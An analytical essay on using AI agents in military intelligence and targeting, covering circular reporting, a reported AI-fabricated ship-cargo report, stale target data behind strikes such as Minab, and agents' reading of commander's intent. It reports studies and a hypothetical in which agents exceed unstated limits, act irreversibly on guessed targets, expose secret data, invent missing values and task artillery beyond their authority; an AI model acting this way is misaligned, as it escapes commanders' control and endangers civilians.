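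Documents that repeat the same claim can also come to look like independent confirmation of it. By 08:00 the database contains a summary, an estimate and a target list that all place a fuel company in square 4172. An agent at the division above searches for the unit, finds three documents from two staff sections, and writes that multiple reports confirm its location. A drone crew sent to look for a fuel company sees lorries under trees and reports that they fit the description. The sighting is some new evidence, but the crew's instructions shaped how they interpreted it.

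Counting reports from the same source as independent creates false confidence. Suppose an analyst initially gives a 20% chance that a fuel company is in the square, and a report of the company is four times as likely if it is there as if it is not. One report raises the chance to 50%, two independent reports raise it to 80%, and three raise it to 94%. If all three come from the same intercept, the chance should still be 50%. If they come from an invention, it should stay at 20%, because an invention carries no information about the enemy.

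Circular reporting, in which repetitions of a single source's claim are mistaken for independent confirmation, is much older than AI. The US case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested almost entirely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made his story up. A human staff might produce three documents repeating such a claim in a morning, while a group of agents that read and write to a shared database could produce hundreds, each with slightly different wording that hides the common origin.

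### What the sourcing rules can catch

US intelligence agencies already have rules against most of this. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express and explain uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. It also assigns probability ranges to terms, so that "likely" or "probably" means a chance of 55% to 80%. Directive 206 requires analytic products that the agencies circulate to cite the sources of the information that matters to their conclusions, and to describe what affects the quality of those sources.

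An agent can easily satisfy the form of these rules by putting a citation after every sentence and choosing "likely" from the approved list. The table compares this formal compliance with each rule's purpose.

| Requirement | What an agent can do | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Cite the source of each important fact (206) | Supply a citation every time, though it may not support the claim | Whether the passage contains the fact, given access to it |
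| Describe the source's quality (203 and 206) | Copy a description from the original report, or invent one | Whether the description matches the original |
| State how likely a judgement is (203) | Use the approved words | Very little in one product; a long record of predictions would show whether "likely" came true 55% to 80% of the time |
| Separate information from judgement (203) | Label sentences as one or the other | Whether each item labelled as information appears in a source |
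| Consider alternatives (203) | Produce several explanations quickly | Whether they fit the evidence, which takes expertise |

Agents are better than tired analysts at listing alternative explanations. An analyst at the end of a night shift may write down one reason for the tanks on the road, while an agent can draft five. Agents are weakest at judging how likely each explanation is. When a human analyst writes "likely", a colleague can ask why, and the answer usually shows how the analyst weighed the reports. An agent asked the same question generates new text, which may not describe how it chose the word.

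Software could enforce part of the sourcing rule better than people do. A program can search the cited intercept for the grid reference "4172" and block the sentence if those digits aren't there. It can also attach the original intercept's number to every document that draws on it, so that the division's agent would count one source instead of three. These checks work well for names, numbers, dates and places, but poorly for a sentence such as "the enemy is preparing to withdraw", which may not appear word for word in any source.

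An officer without clearance for the original intercepts has to rely on someone else's description of them. The two directives govern analytic products, so they cover the summary and perhaps the estimate, but not an order to an artillery battalion.

### The Chinese ship

In one public case, an AI-generated falsehood reached a live military operation. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing people familiar with the episode.

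*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation.

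One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war". No official has publicly confirmed the sources' account. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

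It is still unclear whether the error was a hallucination in the strict sense. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and nobody has published the manifest or the chatbot's answer. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear components, or it may have misread an ambiguous entry, such as a pump or an alloy with both civilian and nuclear uses, which would be closer to a misjudgement. The description "entirely false" fits an invention better, but it comes from one person.

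How the error spread is clearer, and it closely resembles what happened in the fuel company's case. The second use of AI put the chatbot's answer into the familiar layout of an intelligence report, and readers apparently took it for conventional analysis. Officials exposed the mistake simply by opening the underlying intelligence, but they did so only after aircraft had taken off. CNN also found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

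No public account shows that a hallucination led to a completed strike or boarding, but one could have happened without becoming public. The ship incident stayed secret for months, and a false target that nobody traced back to its source would look like an ordinary intelligence failure. The analyst in the ship incident handled each step personally and could have stopped after reading the chatbot's first answer. An agent with access to the same databases and a messaging tool could identify the cargo, format the report and send it before any analyst had read it.

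## Outdated and disconnected data behind mistaken strikes

An agent can copy its sources accurately and still mislead a commander. When the imaginary brigade's agent looked up the enemy tank battalion, the order-of-battle database returned a position that was four days old. If the agent writes that the battalion is in the wood west of the river and cites the record, its report will match the source, but the tanks may have left days ago.

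Outdated data is information that is no longer true but that people or software still treat as current. An officer can catch a hallucination by opening the cited record and seeing that the claim isn't there, but this check misses outdated data because the record does contain the claim. To find the error, someone has to consult a second source or look at the ground again. A more accurate language model doesn't solve this, since an agent that never invents anything will still pass on the wrong records it finds.

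Records go out of date at different speeds. A tank battalion's position may be useless after a few hours, while a building usually keeps the same use for years. Suppose 1% of the buildings on a target list change use each year. Three years after the last check, about 3% of the records will be wrong, and after seven years nearly 7% will be, or about 68 on a list of 1,000 targets.

Agents can also make old information look new, because an estimate that an agent writes this morning carries this morning's date, however old the position in it is. A database that stores only the date of the last edit has the same weakness. A record may be dated last week because a clerk corrected the spelling of a site's name, even though nobody has looked at the site for ten years.

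Data is disconnected when the correct information exists in a system that the people making the decision don't search. An outdated record often stays in use as a result. Four mistaken US strikes show how outdated and disconnected data can kill people, and three of them happened before language models reached headquarters.

### Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target, believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, which was in fact about 300 metres away. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that July that his officers had the arms agency's correct street address but worked out its position on the map from the house numbers on parallel streets.

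The military's databases of protected sites should have revealed the error, but they still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, in another part of the city. The maps that the officers used didn't show the new embassy either, and satellite images showed no flag or other sign of one. Some US officials knew where the embassy was, but nobody asked them. Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, reported in Beijing in June 1999 that reviewers had compared the target's coordinates with a database entry that came from the original proposal, so the two matched. China has never accepted that the strike was an accident.

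The US military had correct, up-to-date information about the hospital it attacked in Kunduz, Afghanistan. On 3 October 2015, a US gunship fired on the hospital, which belonged to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, for about half an hour, killing at least 42 people. The crew believed they were attacking an Afghan intelligence compound about 400 metres away, which the Taliban had seized. The charity had sent US forces the hospital's coordinates days earlier, and the hospital was on the no-strike list, the military's record of places it must not attack.

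US Central Command's inquiry, released in April 2016, found that the crew had taken off early without that list. The plane then moved to avoid a suspected missile, which threw off its aim, and the coordinates it had received led to an open field. The crew looked for a building that fitted the description they had heard over the radio and settled on the hospital. Just before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters. The headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates were on it.

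The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. US forces were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that they expected to carry a bomb to the airport, where a suicide attack had killed 13 American service members three days before. They followed the wrong Corolla for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and was carrying water containers. His employer could have identified him, and the drone's video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch.

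Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reported in November 2021 that the team had interpreted what it saw to fit what it expected, and that communication had broken down. He recommended assigning someone to argue against the team's conclusion. The strike happened because the team misunderstood observations that were minutes old, not because of a database error.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) attributes both Afghan strikes to the same habit of mind. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Human staffs make this kind of error often, so a fair judgement of agents has to compare them with those staffs, not with perfection.

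### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. American records listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been part of a Guard naval base. But satellite images show that a wall had separated the building from the base since 2015 and that the building had its own entrances by early 2016, according to a Washington Post report republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. Google Earth showed a play area by 2017.

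*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren. Iranian state media have given higher totals, 175 in some reports and 182 in others.

The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so almost everything known about the American side comes from officials who spoke to reporters, most of them anonymously. They agree that the record was bad but differ on why nobody caught it.

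An American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody changed its record.

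That record sat in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency runs. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is meant to automate much of this work but is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

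MIDB gives each potential target a number and assigns an organisation to keep its record current. One person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that, for the school, this was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff. Months of reporting have not established which organisation it was. A former agency analyst said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to recheck fully developed targets every three to five years. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports him saying that records went unreviewed for much longer, and that his superiors knew and accepted it. Iran had hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of them.

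Reports also describe the imagery behind the strike as seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were all visible from above. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes a 2018 image that already showed painted walls and a football pitch. The age of the imagery therefore can't fully explain the mistake. Either reviewers did not look closely at the imagery they had, or the record was based on something older.

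CNN's sources say that senior officers bypassed alerts warning that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the alerts were built into the software that staff use to develop targets. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two of the sources told Cohen that the officers bypassed the alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets for the start of the war.

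It is unclear whether anyone requested target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. Under US doctrine, vetting is separate from validation, in which the staff and its lawyers check that a strike would serve the commander's aims and be lawful. Validation can't make up for missing vetting, because a lawyer whose file describes a naval facility can only judge whether striking a naval facility would be lawful.

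Target vetting is optional, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command has confirmed only that it reviewed targets before the war. Three people familiar with vetting told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed of the operation.

Few of the civilian-harm specialists who might also have asked questions were left. Under the Biden administration, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and later closed most of that effort, according to Crootof. Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources.

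The Pentagon has also been slow to learn from the case. After a strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages, and the last is a full review of the imagery and other intelligence. CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July and that Central Command had restricted access to the investigators' interviews. Commanders still bombing Iran therefore could not use what those interviews revealed. But a US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that its findings, delivered in April, needed more work because the failures went back years.

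Pressure to publish the findings has grown since September, when the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The findings were still secret on 26 November, after the elections, as O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

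### What part AI played

People arguing about AI's role at Minab often conflate three claims: that AI created the error, that it passed the error on, and that it left people less time to find it.

There is good evidence that people created the error. The site's military label was correct before 2015, and nobody changed it over the following decade. In March, US officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error was more probable. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports the same view from former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They said the base was probably on a list that US planners had built up over decades, while the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. No public account suggests that a language model invented the label.

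AI may well have passed the error on. Bloomberg reported in September, citing people involved in the internal review, that the Maven Smart System included the site among the targets it recommended for the first day. This is compatible with Albergotti's account, because software can recommend a target from an old list. The reports don't establish whether a language model handled the school's record or whether Maven retrieved and ranked it with conventional software. That matters for judging Claude, which was then part of Maven, but the record was wrong in either case.

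*Удар США по школе в Иране* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's findings, reports that some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence by itself. Maven draws on more than 150 data sources, which may have led staff to believe that it compared them. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. If both accounts are accurate, these staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not think it was providing.

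The claim about time is harder to settle. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven cut work on target lists from hours in earlier wars to minutes. The international lawyers Woodcock and Dorsey argue that people doubt, verify and weigh the law during the slow parts of targeting, so removing those parts also removes chances to catch a bad record. They cite a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A staff that chooses to plan too fast for anyone to verify targets makes that duty harder to meet.

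However, the school's record had been wrong for about ten years, and analysts could have corrected it at any point in that time. A few more hours before the strike would have helped only if someone had used them to look at the building. Commanders also chose the pace, and they could have used the time Maven saved to vet every target on the list. By CNN's account, they bypassed even the warnings they had.

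Bloomberg's account is the most detailed, and it lists overreliance on AI as one cause among several. It is more convincing than the claim that AI had nothing to do with the strike, because it explains both how the record became wrong and how it was passed on. But it comes from unnamed people, some of whom may want to shift part of the blame to a machine, just as some of Albergotti's sources may have wanted to protect a programme they believed in. If the account is right, Maven could have contributed to the strike without having any flaw of its own. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up the error.

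### Agents as cross-checkers

The same technology might prevent such strikes. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Albergotti says AI would be unlikely to make the Minab error, since an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

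Albergotti's claim is true only of a system built to look for such errors. Bloomberg reports that Maven had the record and did not flag it. Erfan writes that after the strike, Palantir added a function to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. Palantir has not published how often the function works.

The four strikes give a rough idea of what an agent with this job could have caught.

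| Strike | What the agent would have needed | Would it have caught the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | A current map showing the embassy | Probably today; not with the maps the CIA used in 1999 |
| Kunduz | The no-strike list and the coordinates the crew sent | Yes, if the alert had reached the crew in the minute or so before they fired |
| Kabul | The driver's identity and employer | Probably not, because no target record was wrong |
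| Minab | The 2019 note, a public map or a recent image | Probably, but commanders would still have had to act on it |

An ordinary program could have done the check needed at Kunduz without a language model. It can calculate the distance between two points and raise an alarm if one is on a no-strike list, and it will do so the same way every time. A language model is useful when the evidence is text, such as an analyst's free-text note or a business listing in Persian. A sensible design would use ordinary software for coordinates and dates, and an agent for text that ordinary software can't interpret.

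Such an agent could not have found the 2019 note without a connection to the tool that held it, and building that connection is the same slow database work that has delayed MARS. Looking up future targets on a commercial search engine would reveal them to the company that runs it, so the military would have to copy whole public maps and directories onto its classified network. It would also have to keep those copies up to date, or the cross-check would itself rely on outdated data.

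The agent must also recognise that two records describe the same place. English-language reports spell the school's name in at least four ways, including Shajareh Tayyebeh and Shajaret Tayebe, so a search by name could easily miss it. Coordinates work better, but one entry in a target database may cover a whole base while a public map marks each building separately. At Minab, the agent would have had to conclude that one building inside the base's old boundary was no longer part of it.

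New imagery helps only if the software can interpret it. Air Force Times reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures come from Pentagon data published in 2024, so current systems may do much better. Detecting a change between an old image and a new one is also easier than identifying every object in the new one. Albergotti's sources say the military already has software for this, but reviewers normally use it only on sites that look odd to them. An agent could run the comparison on every target.

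Even a fairly crude checker could save analysts a lot of work. If the agent checked the list of 1,000 targets with 68 wrong records, caught 90% of the wrong ones and falsely flagged 5% of the rest, it would raise about 108 flags, of which 61 would be real. At 20 minutes a flag, analysts would need 36 hours to review them, compared with 333 hours to check all 1,000 targets by hand. But about seven wrong records would go unflagged. If the staff took the missing flag as proof that a record was correct, those seven would be more dangerous than before, because nobody would look at them again.

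These error rates are invented, and the military would have to measure the real ones. It could take sites whose use is known to have changed, give the agent only the information available before the records were corrected, and count both the misses and the false alarms. The test should include sites with no recent image. In the agent logs that Roig read by hand, models often replaced a missing item with something similar, and a checker that did this might approve a building based on a photograph of the one next door.

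Someone must then correct the master record. The 2019 analyst wrote down the change, but the target database stayed the same. An agent with permission to edit that database could fix thousands of records, but it could also introduce thousands of mistakes, such as labelling a school as a barracks or the reverse. It would be safer for the agent to propose each change, with evidence, for an analyst to confirm. Most of this work should be done in peacetime, when an analyst can spend 20 minutes checking a wrong flag without holding up aircraft.

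None of this helps if commanders ignore the result. If CNN's sources are right, officers went ahead at Minab despite a software warning that the intelligence was old. The form of the warning may have contributed. If records on Iran often went unreviewed for years, as the former analyst says, the same alert would have appeared beside many real military sites and told commanders little about any of them. A message that a particular building has a playground, a separate entrance and a school's listing in a business directory would be much harder to dismiss. The software could also keep a flagged target off the strike list until a named officer had reviewed the evidence and recorded a reason for overriding the flag. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them.

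## How agents read a commander's intent

An agent with accurate, current records can still recommend the wrong action if it misreads what the commander wants. Human subordinates misread their commanders too. The US Army tries to limit the damage through mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how.

The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) is based on the view that no plan can cover every possibility and that the people closest to a battle often understand it best. When the plan stops working, they rely on the commander's intent, a statement of at most a brief paragraph that also sets the limits of their initiative. The commander writes it personally and delivers it face to face where possible so that subordinates can ask what it means.

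### What an intent statement leaves out

A commander's statement of intent is incomplete on purpose. A commander who wrote down what to do in every case would be writing another plan, and subordinates need the intent most when the plan has failed. They work out what the statement omits from what they share with the commander, including doctrine, a professional vocabulary, past exercises, and trust built over time.

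The manual's example is from the American Civil War. In April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the enemy's war resources. Grant let Sherman decide how to do it, but asked to see his plan as early as possible. In his reply, Sherman restated the aim in his own words and said it meant keeping Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant.

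Giving subordinates more freedom can also make them harder to coordinate. In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, Moshe Dayan gave his brigades little more than a destination and a deadline, and one brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. The U.S. Army advises tighter control when several units must act in close sequence, such as during a river crossing.

A language model may have learned the doctrine and vocabulary from its training text, but it has never been on an exercise with the commander. Its only information about the commander is what the staff put in its input.

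### How often officers match their commander's intent

Human officers miss a commander's intent more often than doctrine might suggest. Lawrence Shattuck, a lieutenant colonel who taught at West Point, tested four active-duty battalions and reported the results in Military Review (2000). Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order that included a statement of intent. The battalion's four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander.

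An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion, describing events that the orders did not cover. In one, the companies could not complete their own missions but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, they had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander said what he expected each company commander to do, the company commanders said what they would do, and the battalion commander judged whether their answers matched his.

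The company commander's decision matched what the battalion commander expected in 17 of 32 cases, or 53%. In three of those, the company commander had misinterpreted the information and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In another three, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander gave credit for thinking along the right lines. Without those six, the rate is 11 of 32, or 34%.

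The study covered only 32 cases, from four battalions. With that many cases, a measured rate of 53% is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 69%. The score also measures agreement with the superior, so a company commander who had a better idea would count as a mismatch.

The match rate showed no link to how long company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders, which ranged from one week to 21 months. Successful officers worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, went back to the intent statement, and planned to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Unsuccessful officers generally did not refer to the statement. Some stuck to their assigned mission after a nearby event had put the whole operation at risk, a few would not act without more information, and some disagreed with their commander about what a term such as "delay" meant.

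Commanders cause some of the confusion. Shattuck quotes a brigade commander whose written intent was mostly instructions on method. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify the mission, the brigade commander replied with some frustration that if the battalion got this part wrong, another task force would not get through. Shattuck thought this reply was arguably clearer than the written statement.

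### Three ways to misread one order

Suppose the brigade's commander wants to stop the enemy tank battalion from crossing the river. The nearest bridge is down, so both sides need the next one. The commander's order is: "Deny the enemy the bridge from 20:00. Purpose: keep his tanks west of the river so that 2nd Brigade can cross at noon tomorrow." An agent has to turn this order into a detailed plan and send requests to the units involved. It could misread the order in three ways.

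An agent can follow the words of an order in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent ordered to deny a bridge to the enemy plans to blow it up at 20:00. This would carry out the order but leave 2nd Brigade without a bridge to cross when it arrives the next day.

**Pursuing the purpose beyond the authority given.** The agent recognises that 2nd Brigade needs the bridge and calculates that destroying the tanks before they arrive is the surest way to protect it. It sends a fire mission to a neighbouring brigade's artillery, which was covering that brigade's own troops. The plan serves the purpose and might work, but the agent's commander has no authority over those guns.

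**Filling a gap with a default nobody chose.** The agent leaves the bridge standing and uses only its own brigade's engineers, who will lay mines on the western approach. The planning software has a setting for how many hours the mines stay active before they self-destruct. The order gives no figure, so the agent leaves the setting at its default of 48 hours. At noon, 2nd Brigade crosses the bridge and drives into a live minefield.

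A reviewer who compares the plan with the stated purpose will catch the demolition. Ordinary software can stop the fire mission by rejecting requests to units that the brigade doesn't control. The minefield mistake is the hardest to notice, because the plan reads well and the mistake is one number in an annex. It would help if the agent had to list every value that came from neither the order nor the commander.

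### Whether agents ask before acting

A short question to the operations officer could have prevented all three mistakes, but an agent that asked about everything would be of little use. The U.S. Army tells subordinates to report a new situation and propose a response if there is time. If they can't reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, they should act. If they are unsure whether to ask or act, they should act, as long as they stay within the commander's intent. Some tests of AI, such as HiL-Bench, described in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), now penalise agents both for asking needless questions and for failing to ask necessary ones.

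In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when instructions are ambiguous or incomplete. They wrote 48 computing tasks in seven versions each. One version was complete. In the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the limits on what the agent may do were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four software packages, three times per version, a total of 20,160 runs.

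| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
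| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

With complete instructions, agents kept to the limits in almost 99% of runs, so a commander who writes the limits down can expect these agents to respect them nearly always. When the limits were left out, agents finished just as often but almost never stayed within them. They also rarely asked about the limits, because an agent can carry on without a limit but gets stuck without a goal.

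The zero in the last row makes the agents look worse than they were, because Huang and colleagues scored them against rules they had never seen. A sensible new employee might have guessed some of those rules, though. In one pairing of model and software, the agent exposed secret or internal data in 134 of 141 runs when the limits were missing, and in one of 141 when they were stated. A captain knows without being told that the neighbouring brigade's guns are off limits, but a staff that expects an agent to know this is relying on training the agent hasn't had.

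The researchers never answered the agents' questions, so many runs that stopped to ask counted as unfinished. They estimate that answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the limits were missing.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* that naming the exact target matters more than explaining the aim. They gave agents 69 system-administration tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service, and worded each request 32 ways without changing the correct action. When the request identified its target exactly, 68% of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct. With the vaguest descriptions of the target, that fell to 9%, and the agent acted on a wrong object in 75% of the runs. Vagueness about the intended action did less harm, lowering the share of correct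 runs from 51% to 29%.

Agents were about as likely to act when a mistake would spread to shared or live systems (64% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). If staff agents behave the same way, they will be about as likely to act when a mistake would damage the only bridge in the sector as when it would damage a drainage ditch.

In Ji and colleagues' study, agents asked in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, and the rate depended heavily on the software around the model. One OpenAI model asked in 32% of runs with OpenAI's own software package and 11% with another. A headquarters therefore has to test the whole system it will use. Ji and colleagues mostly used small models, and neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, which may ask more sensibly.

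When agents don't ask for missing information, they often make it up. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises an earlier test, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents tended to invent missing values for tool requests. The 48 hours in the minefield plan is an error of this kind. In another test, ten models all asked too rarely, and the problem got worse as conversations grew longer.

Training can improve how agents ask for clarification, though instructions alone may not. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models guided only by a prompt either asked every time or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They trained a small model with two rewards. The first measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, so a question is rewarded only if the reply helps. The second depends on whether the request was ambiguous,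 which teaches the model when to ask. The trained model beat the best existing method on three sets of questions, although that method used a larger model. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask about software tasks matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Asking more often brought no improvement or made results worse. Neither study used military orders.

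Agents could also copy the U.S. Army practice in which subordinates, where possible, report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander objects. A human company takes time to move, which gives the commander a chance to object. An agent can send its requests a second after its report, so the software would have to impose a delay.

### The argument that mission command cannot be automated

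Better questions would not resolve the objection that Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) raise in *AI Command and Staff*. They divide command into a science of control, the procedures and information systems that AI may help with, and an art that rests on judgement, intuition and a bond with the troops. They argue that command decisions often have no precedent and so require abductive reasoning, which they define as drawing inferences about problems never met before. In their view, generative models cannot reason this way by design, because they reason inductively from patterns in past data. *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) made much the same argument and added that more data or computing power would not help.

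Wilcox and Metcalf draw on evidence they call anecdotal, from an exercise on 1 July 2025. Officers on the basic course for Army strategists used Scale AI's Donovan system to write US policy responses to a Chinese cyber-attack. Donovan ran on GPT-4o in another exercise that month. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. The lead facilitator then remarked that students had stopped addressing Taiwan since it dropped out of the news. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan had not raised it either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model could not suggest something that nothing in its input pointed to.

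The exercise is weak evidence of a limit on models in general. Taiwan is among the most discussed subjects in US-Chinese relations, so a lack of precedent does not explain why the model failed to mention it. A simpler explanation is that nobody asked Donovan what the group had left out. The students missed Taiwan too, and that does not show that Army strategists are incapable of abduction. The facilitator spotted the omission by noticing a pattern across several groups of students, which is induction. Donovan also had weaknesses of its own. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, criticise its computation and geospatial reasoning and describe procurement problems that hindered improvements.

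The claim that models cannot reason abductively is also outdated. Abduction usually means finding the explanation that best fits the evidence, as a doctor does with symptoms. The brigade's agent does this when it infers from tanks on a road, a message about fuel and a broken bridge that the battalion is heading for the next crossing. In a stricter sense, abduction means reasoning without precedent, and models have since proved mathematical results that appeared in no earlier text. Unlike a proof, however, a guess about an enemy's plan may be impossible to check until the enemy moves.

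The tests of vague instructions point to a different weakness. Ji and colleagues report that, in the logs, agents infer a plausible target from whatever they find nearby and act on it without confirmation, even when the action is irreversible.

Human officers do not set an unreachable standard either. In the cases Shattuck studied, company commanders with the same doctrine and training as their superiors matched the intent a third to a half of the time, and those who had served longer under their commander did no better. That weakens the claim that reading intent depends on a personal bond, although 16 officers are too few to settle it. Officers who matched the intent tended to have habits such as rereading it and coordinating with neighbouring units, which software can require an agent to follow every time.

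No published study appears to have tested an agent this way, though it would take little effort. A staff could give the agent the battalion order and the two situation reports, run it 20 times, and compare its answers with those of the battalion commander and the company commanders. Before an operation, a staff could also use this method to ask the agent what it would do if, for example, 2nd Brigade were a day late. Asking the agent to restate the intent would be a weaker check, because the company commanders had all briefed their plans back and many still missed the intent once the plan broke down.

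Wilcox and Metcalf are more convincing on responsibility. Under Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for what subordinates do with it. Commanders give more authority to people whose judgement they have seen at work. A supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the commander's experience of the old model's judgement would then be of little use.

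### Fluent plans that hide a choice

An agent can also follow every word of the intent and still leave open which objective comes first when resources run short. Denzel (2026) makes this argument in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, published in the online magazine War on the Rocks. He is a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, where his team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through Maven for campaign planning. He found that models readily produce orderly plans with evenly weighted objectives and a task for every problem. In his view, campaigns usually fail because nobody decided which objective takes priority, and a balanced plan makes that omission easy to overlook.

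For the bridge, such a plan might read, "Deny the crossing to the enemy while preserving it for follow-on forces." Both aims come from the order, and the sentence sounds like a decision. But if enemy tanks reach the bridge at 03:00, the engineers must either blow it up or risk losing it, and the plan doesn't help them choose.

Denzel acknowledges that human staffs wrote evasive plans long before AI. But writing one used to take so much work that planners had to dwell on the difficult parts, and a model removes that work. He reports seeing staffs accept coherent AI recommendations as a substitute for a decision. His evidence is his own experience, and he gives no count of how often this happened or how often it happened before.

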